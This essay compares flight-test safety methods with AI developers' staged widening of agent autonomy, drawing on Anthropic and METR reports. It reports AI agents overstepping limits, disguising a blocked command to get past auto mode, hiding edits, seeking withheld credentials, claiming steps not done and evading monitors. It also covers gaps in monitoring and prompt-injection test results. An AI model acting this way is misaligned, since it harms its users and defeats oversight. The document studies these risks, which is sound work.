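To stop a test in time, someone has to see the trouble during the flight. For the X-15, NASA and the Air Force built a range about 400 miles long, with radar and telemetry stations at Ely and Beatty in Nevada and at Edwards. Engineers could watch trends in the readings throughout a flight and advise the pilot. Control rooms later gained the authority to end a test.

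Staff in a modern control room sort measurements by what happens if one is lost. Losing one that is needed only for data pauses the test while an engineer decides whether the point is still worth flying. "Safety-of-test" readings, such as wing vibration during a flutter test, must stay within set limits during each test point. "Safety-of-flight" readings need watching for the whole flight, including between points. If a reading in either safety category is missing, the test generally does not go ahead, however well the aircraft seems to be flying.

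In envelope expansion, the control room clears the aircraft from one test point to the next, so the pilot cannot treat silence as permission to continue. Demsher also says that people in the control room could cause an accident. If they misread a safety limit, investigators may find their organisation at fault, even if someone else owns the aircraft. Their commander can refuse to let them monitor test points they aren't trained for.

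Engineers in a control room need time to notice a problem and warn the pilot. Suppose an aircraft is gaining 2 knots per second. If an engineer takes two seconds to recognise a growing vibration and call the pilot, and the pilot takes another second to respond, the aircraft will gain 6 knots after the first sign of trouble. Flutter can set in within those 6 knots, so the limits used during the build-up have to be far enough below the flutter speed for the pilot to be warned and respond in time.

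What ground controllers can see also matters. When Adams lost control of his X-15 in 1967, the control room was receiving data throughout the flight but had no display of the aircraft's heading, so the engineers could not tell him that he was flying sideways. They were monitoring for dangers they had learned to expect from earlier flights, and Adams's problem was a different one. The accident board recommended adding a heading display.

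### Everest's warning about the F-100A

The F-100A shows that a competent warning is of little use if the people in charge can disregard it. Everest, who later flew the X-2, evaluated the new fighter for the Air Force and reported that its handling was dangerous, but operational pilots who tried it praised it. The Air Force went ahead with production and lost four aircraft and two pilots before engineers fixed the inertia coupling problem with a larger tail.

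Both opinions may have been honest, because a test pilot deliberately looks for the conditions in which an aircraft misbehaves, while an operational pilot trying a new fighter is likely to notice its speed and climb. An aircraft can be pleasant to fly in most conditions and still go violently out of control in a fast roll. Even several good reports from the middle of the envelope don't disprove a bad report from near its edge, because they cover different conditions.

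Production also made the mistake more dangerous and harder to correct. While a few test pilots were flying the aircraft, they could have learned from one another. Once the factory was delivering it to squadrons, many pilots could meet the hazard before anyone had explained it, and every correction meant rebuilding finished aircraft.

Today's procedure would give the commander a written warning like Everest's, but the commander could still accept the risk. Test safety rules also do not decide whether the Air Force buys an aircraft. They would have helped protect Everest during his test flights, but not the squadrons that later flew the fighter.

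### The rolls before the G650 crash

The Gulfstream G650 programme had warnings too, but its engineers misunderstood them. On 2 April 2011, a crew was practising a take-off in a G650 business jet at Roswell, New Mexico, with one engine reduced to idle. Just after the jet left the ground, its right wing stalled and dropped, and the wingtip struck the runway. The jet slid off the runway and caught fire, and the two pilots and two flight test engineers died.

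A wing close to the ground produces more lift at a given angle but stalls at a lower one. Gulfstream had overestimated the angle at which the wing would stall near the ground. This error removed the safety margin, and because the stall warning relied on the same estimate, the wing stalled before the crew received any warning.

In its 2012 report on the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a G650's right wing had stalled near the ground in two earlier take-off tests, as it did at Roswell. Both times, in November 2010 and March 2011, the aircraft rolled to the right without any command from the pilot. Gulfstream attributed the rolls to other causes and continued the tests. If it had looked more closely at data it already had, it would have seen that its stall estimate was wrong.

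Gulfstream had also calculated target take-off speeds that were too low. To certify the aircraft, the company had to show that it could reach a certain safe speed by 35 feet above the runway with one engine out. The test pilots kept exceeding the target speeds, and the team responded by having them lift the nose more and more abruptly to make the results match the targets.

The team reversed the logic of envelope expansion by treating the prediction as a goal and adjusting the flying to fit it. Each new attempt looked like a small refinement but reduced the margin before the stall, and nobody was measuring that margin correctly.

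The Safety Board also blamed the way Gulfstream ran the programme. The company was pursuing an aggressive schedule, with certification due in the third quarter of 2011, and had not clearly defined who was responsible for what. Time pressure can affect safety even when nobody knowingly chooses speed over it, because people are drawn to explanations that let tests continue and may not look very hard for more serious ones.

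An independent safety officer like those Edwards requires might have helped, because the people with the deadline would not have made the final decision on whether an uncommanded roll mattered. But an outsider can also accept a plausible but wrong explanation, particularly if only the team's engineers fully understand the data. The Safety Board called for more detailed guidance on how manufacturers should run flight tests.

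### AI pilots in the X-62A

In December 2022, AI agents began flying a real fighter aircraft at Edwards, the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can control it. The flights were part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In September 2023, an agent flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Less than a year later, the Air Force's civilian head, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A while it pursued another jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

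Several of the agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score. Engineers don't write the rules such a network follows, so nobody can check them line by line as with ordinary flight software. The test teams therefore limited what the networks' commands could do to the aircraft.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), written before the first flights, describes a planned test in which a network would fly as wingman to another aircraft. A separate program would intervene if the network's commands threatened to cause a collision. A human safety pilot would be ready to take control at any time as the last line of defence. The planned boundaries left extra room so that the pilots would have time to recover if the software failed. Engineers would plan every scenario and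 run it in simulation before anyone flew it.

The program that checks commands can use a method called a control barrier function. Let *h* be the distance from the aircraft to a boundary that it must not cross, and α a constant that engineers choose. The program allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the aircraft is approaching the boundary. If α is 0.1 per second, the aircraft may close in at up to 300 metres per second when it is 3,000 metres away, 100 metres per second at 1,000 metres, and 10 metres per second at 100 metres. A fighter can't fly that slowly, so it has to turn until it is almost parallel to the boundary. As long as the rule holds, the distance never reaches zero.

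The program leaves commands that satisfy the rule unchanged and replaces any others with acceptable ones. The network can therefore fly freely in the middle of its permitted space but has less freedom the closer it gets to the edge. Real versions are more complicated because an aircraft takes time to change direction and can turn only so sharply.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested this approach with a neural network in a detailed simulation of the X-62A. The protection was designed using a simpler model of an aircraft, so the simulation tested whether it still worked when the aircraft behaved more realistically. The simulation also monitored other limits, including those on speed, load factor, roll rate, the angle of the wing to the airflow and the movement of the control surfaces.

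A related system has since completed all 14 test points in a week of flights on the X-62A, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). In some of them, the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. A human gave the commands, so the flights did not show how the system would handle commands from a neural network. A skilled pilot trying to defeat the system is a demanding substitute, but an agent could still produce combinations of commands that no pilot would think of.

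Besides any filter on the agent's commands, the X-62A has an automatic cutoff that disconnects the experimental software and returns control to the safety pilot if a monitored quantity passes its limit. The pilot can also take over before a limit is passed. Neither protection depends on the agent detecting its own mistakes.

The teams could also change the agents often because the limits and the safety pilot stayed the same. A new version could be worse at fighting without necessarily being more dangerous to the crew. In 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The programme would have taken far longer if each new version had needed its own slow build-up from the middle of the envelope.

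### An agent that turned the wrong way

Have Remy, a later project on the X-62A, shows how this worked when agents behaved in ways nobody expected. Students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge missiles. The magazine Aerospace America reports that they began with dozens of agents in simple simulations with randomly varied conditions. The best moved on to more realistic simulations, and at least five reached the aircraft for half a dozen flights in autumn 2025.

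On each flight, the crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and let the agent fly against a simulated missile. The crew took over again when the agent escaped the missile, was hit, or exceeded a safety limit.

Most of the manoeuvres looked familiar to the pilots. But in one case, to go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down, where a human pilot would normally have banked left and pulled. This lifted the crew out of their seats. James Wang, a flight test engineer on board, called his flight "extremely nauseating".

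The test could be safe without anyone predicting that manoeuvre, because a limit on negative load works the same way whether the agent's reason for pushing is good, bad or impossible to identify. In the flutter tests, by contrast, a result that contradicts the model is a reason to stop. Engineers in Have Remy had a good model of the aircraft and a poor one of the agent, but the crew's safety depended mainly on the model of the aircraft.

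The participants concluded from a few flights that their agents had moved successfully from simulation to flight. They did not try to show that the agents could escape every missile, and in some scenarios escape was impossible.

### The F-16 flights of 2026

DARPA has since moved from this single research aircraft to ordinary fighters. In July 2026, it announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida (DARPA, 2026). Aerospace America reports that the first autonomous flight was also in July, although a photo caption in the announcement dates autonomous-systems testing to June. A test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took control back for the landing. A cockpit switch transfers control between the pilot and the agent, and the modification does not change the aircraft's original core software.

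James Valpiani, who managed the programme at the time, told Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information and fought simulations without using live sensors. In the new aircraft, the agents must use the same sensors as a human pilot, with the same gaps and errors.

The programme plans to build up agents' skills in stages, much as human pilots are trained. Agents must first show that they can handle basic flight. They will then practise dogfighting manoeuvres before fighting a single opponent, first within visual range and later beyond it. Finally, they will move on to fights of two against two and four against four. Valpiani says a new human pilot may need one or two years to become proficient at four-against-four fights. Mock dogfights within visual range are already routine for AI systems, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

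Most of the Edwards method transferred to AI pilots because an F-16 can kill its crew in the same ways whoever is flying. It breaks up under too much load and hits the ground if it runs out of height. Sensors measure speed, altitude and load continuously, and human pilots had established the limits over decades. The test teams could therefore let an unpredictable agent fly within a well-known envelope, with a person in the cockpit and a reliable way to disconnect the agent.

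The same protections are much less effective against an agent's errors of judgement. An agent can mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy while flying at a safe speed, height and load, and the control room would have no reading comparable to damping to show that a mistake was close. The later steps of the F-16 programme depend more on this kind of judgement because they involve several aircraft and uncertain information. Simulated weapons limit the harm a wrong decision can do during the tests.

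DARPA intends eventually to pass the agents on to the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which fly without anyone on board. A crash will no longer kill a pilot, but there will also be no pilot to switch the agent off. Anyone who wants to overrule it will have to do so over a link that an enemy may be trying to jam.

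## How AI developers widen what agents may do on their own work

The agents in the X-62A behaved unpredictably, but within limits that human pilots had established over decades. Nobody has established such limits for an agent that edits a company's code, runs jobs on its computers and works through the night. Even so, AI developers have given agents more and more of this work. They planned some of the steps, while others happened as people got used to supervising agents less. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's descriptions of its own models and staff.

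### A day of tests before internal use

Until early 2026, Anthropic let employees use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, so an early version could go straight into coding agents running in auto mode. The company changed this for Claude Mythos Preview because results during training pointed to an unusually large jump in ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a new 24-hour review meant to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems.

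For those 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of its agentic tools and gave it only to a small group of testers. Specialists in alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time.

In one test of Mythos Preview, another AI model set up simulated situations to provoke bad behaviour. The team repeated this with a version of Mythos Preview altered to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. They also checked whether the model could slip past safeguards, whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. They replayed a week of prompts that employees had given to coding agents. Security specialists tested whether the model would steal its own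 weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's root cryptographic keys.

The team found no evidence that the model consistently pursued harmful goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of obeying it.

But it was better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor. It could also solve harder problems without visible reasoning, which makes hidden planning more plausible. It sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it had not, or submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and employees began using the model on 24 February 2026.

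A test team at Edwards ideally asks for its safety review 40 days before the test, and the reviewers should have no direct stake in the result. Anthropic's review took one day. Its own staff did the testing, and the leaders who approved the model presumably wanted to use it.

Anthropic later called its review a "coarse go/no-go check" and gave three reasons why the review had put too little pressure on the model in long tasks. The AI tester could not convincingly fake very long working sessions, and the worst behaviour was so rare that finding it would have taken a great many sessions. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work across the whole company. The short deadline focused attention on the most blatant failures.

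Restricting access to a small group limits the damage a bad model can do, but also what the testers can learn. Flutter testing mostly avoids this problem because a wing flutters at the same speed whichever pilot is flying, so one crew can find the limit for everyone. An agent's behaviour depends on the task and on what it finds on the computer, so fifty employees with different jobs may see behaviour that five testers would miss.

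### What appeared once employees used the model

Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour only in the weeks of internal use that followed. It recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation job, it ended all similar jobs, including other users' jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version posted an employee's code-related material on a public web page against their wishes.

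Earlier versions also searched the memory of running programs for passwords and access keys, and several times obtained ones that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In a few cases the model tried to hide its actions. One version found a way to edit files without permission and then kept the edits out of the change history. Auto mode stopped another version from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the command and tried again. Auto mode stopped that attempt too.

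To find out how common such behaviour was, Anthropic ran other AI models over records of internal use. They produced these upper limits:

| Behaviour | Share of monitored use |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish a task | under 0.01% of completions |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | under 0.01% of completions |
| Clear dishonesty, such as planting a flaw in test software and reporting it as a discovery | under 0.0002% of completions |
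| Sharing confidential material on pages that outsiders could open | under 0.0002% of completions |
| Clear cover-ups | under one in a million Claude Code transcripts |

A completion is one output from the model, and a single task can involve hundreds of them. A rate of 0.0002 percent is two in a million. That is too rare for a one-day test to reveal reliably, but frequent enough to matter to a company whose agents produce many millions of completions. The figures count only what the monitors examined and recognised, so the true rates could be higher.

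Anthropic admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first gave early versions of the model to its staff, though it did have hints. During training, the model had tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent, usually to download data that made its task easier. In about 0.2 percent of episodes, it had raised its own level of access after hitting an obstacle. Engineers had seen loosely similar behaviour before the release, but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work.

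In the usual alignment tests, every version of Mythos Preview appeared less inclined to misbehave than Opus 4.6, so the tests did not reveal the added risk. Anthropic attributes that risk to the model's greater ability and to the new jobs employees gave it. An aircraft that handles better than its predecessor can likewise be more dangerous if pilots fly it faster and higher.

Anthropic changed the training several times in response and reports that the final version behaves much better, though it still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. The company plans to repeat the review for future models, with a rehearsal on an earlier version and more tests inside the software that agents actually use. The most serious problems nevertheless surfaced during internal use, on the company's working systems.

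### A smaller first step for Model 2

Anthropic took a more gradual approach with a later model, which it calls Model 2. Its Risk Report of August 2026 describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then its strongest released model. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, which quotes the report at length, Anthropic first used Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls. This is close to a build-up, because Anthropic started where a failure would probably do the least harm.

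The review beforehand was still short and consisted mostly of discussions among the main people involved. Most of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but suggests that the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use, since that stage may be the most dangerous.

Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Test flights normally end once an aircraft enters service or its programme closes. A model that only employees use has no such endpoint, so a review designed for a trial period has to protect the company for as long as the model runs.

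### Autonomy that grew with experience

Outsiders cannot identify a test that cleared agents for most of the access they now have at Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that a year earlier the company would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By the time of the article, such access was routine and helped developers get more done. Anthropic credits better training and safeguards with making failures less likely, but the damage from any single failure grows with the access.

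Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that by April, employees were using Mythos Preview for research, model training and security, sometimes with little human involvement, on tasks that could take a specialist hours or days. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic considered, such as tampering with safety research or hiding weaknesses in code. Anthropic therefore could not rely on limited access alone for safety.

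By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Another Claude model was reviewing proposed code changes. Mowshowitz infers from this that people no longer did most of the reviews.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on how this kind of trust grows. It analysed use of Claude Code by customers and staff, mainly by measuring the length of a turn, the time from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed. But the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell back somewhat.

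Turn length rose smoothly, without the jumps at each release that would be expected if better models had caused the rise. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the agent and giving it harder tasks. Turn length is an imperfect measure, since a faster model would finish the same work sooner, and the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

More experienced users also turn off manual approval more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experience may not explain the whole gap, because people who like working with agents are probably more likely to reach 750 sessions.

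Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active supervision, in which people stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That may be partly true, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). None of the five most common reasons was specifically about preventing harm.

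The figures for Anthropic's own staff are more favourable. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that interventions fell because the agent needed less help, not because people had stopped paying attention. But neither number measures rare, damaging mistakes, just as pilots' praise for the F-100A was right about how well it usually flew but didn't account for its rare failures.

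Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. METR's estimate is also for a 50 percent success rate, which is too low to justify leaving an agent unsupervised on important work.

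Human supervision seems to decrease as tasks get more complex. Among customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. In a flight test, by contrast, control room staff watch more closely as the test points become more demanding, although complex tasks for an agent are not always dangerous.

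Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This helps when the model is unsure, but catching errors it makes confidently takes an independent check, like the safety pilot in the X-62A.

### A classifier in place of the user

The permission prompt was supposed to be such an independent check, but Claude Code users approve 97 percent of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, but the same users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they can be critical when they have something substantial to read. Users also started a quarter of interactive sessions in the mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

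Auto mode is a planned replacement for manual approval, a check that habit had already weakened. An AI model called a classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the program returns to manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several customer groups from 14 August 2026, and it is also the default for all Claude Code use inside the company.

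To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

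| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the tester and the classifier both had to approve every command, the tester would have caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed, and 110, about one in ten, would still have got through. Testers also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

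The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so employees guarding a company's real systems might do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The gap is too large for either effect to explain easily. Still, doing better than an inattentive person is a low standard for a safeguard that will run all night. The study also tested single, obviously dangerous commands, and an agent could do harm through a series of commands that each look innocent.

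Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded 6.3 percent of the manual-approval sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto-mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Outside firms attacked the classifier more deliberately. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Many of the improvements also applied to attacks Apollo had kept secret, so the classifier had not simply learned the known examples.

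Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable automated-approval setting called Auto-review. Attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol in that setting succeeded 5.83 percent of the time, or in about 42 of 720 attempts.

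Anthropic paid for this comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review afterwards. Even without auto mode, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so most of Claude's advantage came from the models themselves, and the test is better evidence about them than about the classifier.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company:

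- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, it tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs, and to delete jobs in a way that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training.
- An employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

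In each case, the agent found a safer way or asked the user. All three times, the agent had been trying to do an assigned job by reckless means, as in most of the earlier incidents with Mythos Preview. These cases are evidence that the classifier is useful, but also that agents in ordinary use still proposed actions that could have seriously harmed the company.

The program that checked commands on the X-62A had a similar but easier job, because it could work from measured positions. The classifier has to judge what a command means and whether the user would want it, so it can be wrong even when its information is correct. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

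### Monitoring with gaps

Anthropic also reviews its agents' actions afterward. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, lists how much internal traffic each automated monitor covers. One monitor scans all of the model's outputs that include extended reasoning and come from the most common agent tools. A stronger monitor, which also scans the prompts, covers a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of most other internal tool-use traffic.

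More software then filters the alerts, and researchers read about 50 of the most worrying cases each week. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but Mowshowitz points out that in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. That may be tolerable if the filter misses problems at random, since researchers would eventually see repeated misbehaviour, but it is much worse if the filter always misses the same kind of behaviour.

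In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic also knows of simple ways to switch the monitoring off, but withheld the details so that future models would not learn them from public text.

The August report discloses a serious lapse. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks switched off. Nobody was monitoring those agents either, and one deleted many jobs.

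People noticed the deletions because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of the most sensitive computers.

Rules like those at Edwards on missing safety readings and aircraft changes would probably have prevented this. The agent ran without any equivalent of telemetry, and nobody had revisited its instructions as agents became more capable.

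### Risk reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model changes the analysis. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

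METR has reviewed several of these documents, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. According to the review, models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A flight test team in that position would have lost its most useful instrument and would be relying on the crew's impressions.

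Anthropic controls much of what METR's reviewers see and publish. For Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a plausible commercial and safety reason, but readers cannot check METR's reasoning without the evidence.

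In its review of the August report's section on automated research, METR (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automated research. Anthropic had judged that the models had not crossed it.

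The disagreement matters because Anthropic planned to have protections in place by the time its models reached that threshold. One is an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. If METR's suspicion is right, the models reached the threshold while employees could still run agents without monitoring.

METR published this view in November, nearly four months after the date the report covers, and employees had been using the models throughout. A safety board at Edwards, by contrast, gives its view before the flight. METR can embarrass a company that gets its risk assessment wrong, but it cannot make the company wait for METR's view before using a model.

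For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how employees used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion, that such agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. The risk is therefore not limited to one company. The companies' safeguards may differ, however, so Anthropic's 24-hour review is not evidence of what the others do.

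### Legal duties and the dropped pause

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, three sets of rules now cover developers' internal use of AI models: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three call for developers of the most advanced models to make and carry out plans for managing the risks of internal use. Developers must also write reports describing their safeguards and the remaining risks.

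Maheshwari and colleagues propose one reporting standard that would satisfy all three. They recommend that developers write a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and that the report argue why this use is safe. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public learned of it, so a report that appears only at release would come after much of the risk it describes.

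These duties resemble a test team's safety plan, which a commander signs. But none of the duties Maheshwari and colleagues describe requires an outsider to approve a model before employees use it.

A developer could still commit in advance to stop. Anthropic had unilateral commitments to pause, but it dropped them in February 2026, the month its employees started using Mythos Preview. Its policy still has thresholds and planned protections, but crossing a threshold no longer commits the company to stop unilaterally.

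Mowshowitz recalls that the original idea was for developers to commit in advance to specific responses if specific things happened. He now expects a developer whose model crosses a threshold without seeming harmful to rewrite the threshold or find a way around it. A test team at Edwards, by contrast, cannot lower its own risk rating. Mowshowitz accepts that good evidence can justify looser rules, but thinks developers should need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when a model is about to break the rule they want to loosen.

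### Which stages have a counterpart in flight testing

Most of the planned stages at Anthropic have a partial counterpart in flight testing. The everyday growth of autonomy does not.

| Stage | Planned or habitual | Flight-test counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour review before internal use | Planned, new in February 2026 | The safety review before a test, but much shorter and without independent reviewers |
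| Model 2 used first where controls were better | Planned | The first points of a build-up |
| Wider access, longer turns and fewer interventions | Mostly habitual | None |
| Auto mode | Planned, after users stopped reading prompts carefully | The program that checked commands on the X-62A |
| Monitoring of past actions | Planned, with gaps | Analysis of recorded data after a flight, but not a control room |
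| METR's reviews | Planned, on terms agreed with the company | An outside safety review, but usually after use has begun and with no effect on who must approve it |
| Reports required by law | Planned by legislators and regulators | The written safety plan, without a commander's approval |

A flight test team would treat a change from one-hour to four-hour unsupervised runs as a test point. It would write down beforehand how often it expected the classifier to block the agent, run a few such tasks on systems where mistakes would do little harm, and stop if blocks were more frequent than predicted. In Claude Code, a user can make the same change by setting a longer task and leaving it unattended.

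## Whether small steps give warning before an AI agent fails

Small steps protect a flutter test crew because engineers can calculate where the limit is, change only a few quantities, and see damping fall before the wing breaks. A developer that lengthened an AI agent's unsupervised runs in the same way would learn much less from each step, because agents meet these conditions only in part.

### Predictions that a test could contradict

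Flutter engineers write down the damping they expect before a flight, but AI developers seldom commit to a comparable number. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, criticises Anthropic for making few falsifiable predictions about long tasks and for giving no rough estimate of how much misbehaviour would suggest that the model had dangerous goals. METR rated the missing estimate a minor issue and agreed that the overall risk was very low. Still, a team without an expected rate cannot easily tell a normal number of incidents from a warning.

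Developers have one useful forecast, the trend in their models' abilities. Mythos Preview improved by more than Anthropic expected from that trend. Early signs of its strength led to the 24-hour review, so the unusual result slowed Anthropic down, but only by a day.

The trend helps predict a model's capabilities, but not its behavior. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the first two results. UK AISI tested only a limited number of scenarios, and the three models differ in training as well as ability.

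Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to be unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR thought the changes in scale and training were too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It wanted evidence from earlier experiments in which similar changes had left a model's behaviour much the same. A collection of such experiments could help developers predict how a new model will behave, as wind tunnel tests help designers predict how a new aircraft will fly.

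### The rule of three

Without a quantity like damping to measure, developers mostly count failures. Suppose that an agent has the same probability p of failing on every task, and that one result does not affect the next. The probability that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

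(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, an AI agent that has completed 100 tasks without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 percent. After 3,000 such tasks, the bound falls to one in a thousand, so an Edwards safety board would need about 3,000 flights without a failure to confirm a risk that low.

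The same calculation shows how long a developer must look for a rare behaviour. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs about 3/p trials. Some of Mythos Preview's misbehaviour had an estimated upper limit of 2 in a million completions. At that rate, the developer would need about 1.5 million completions:

| Completions examined | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
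|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% |
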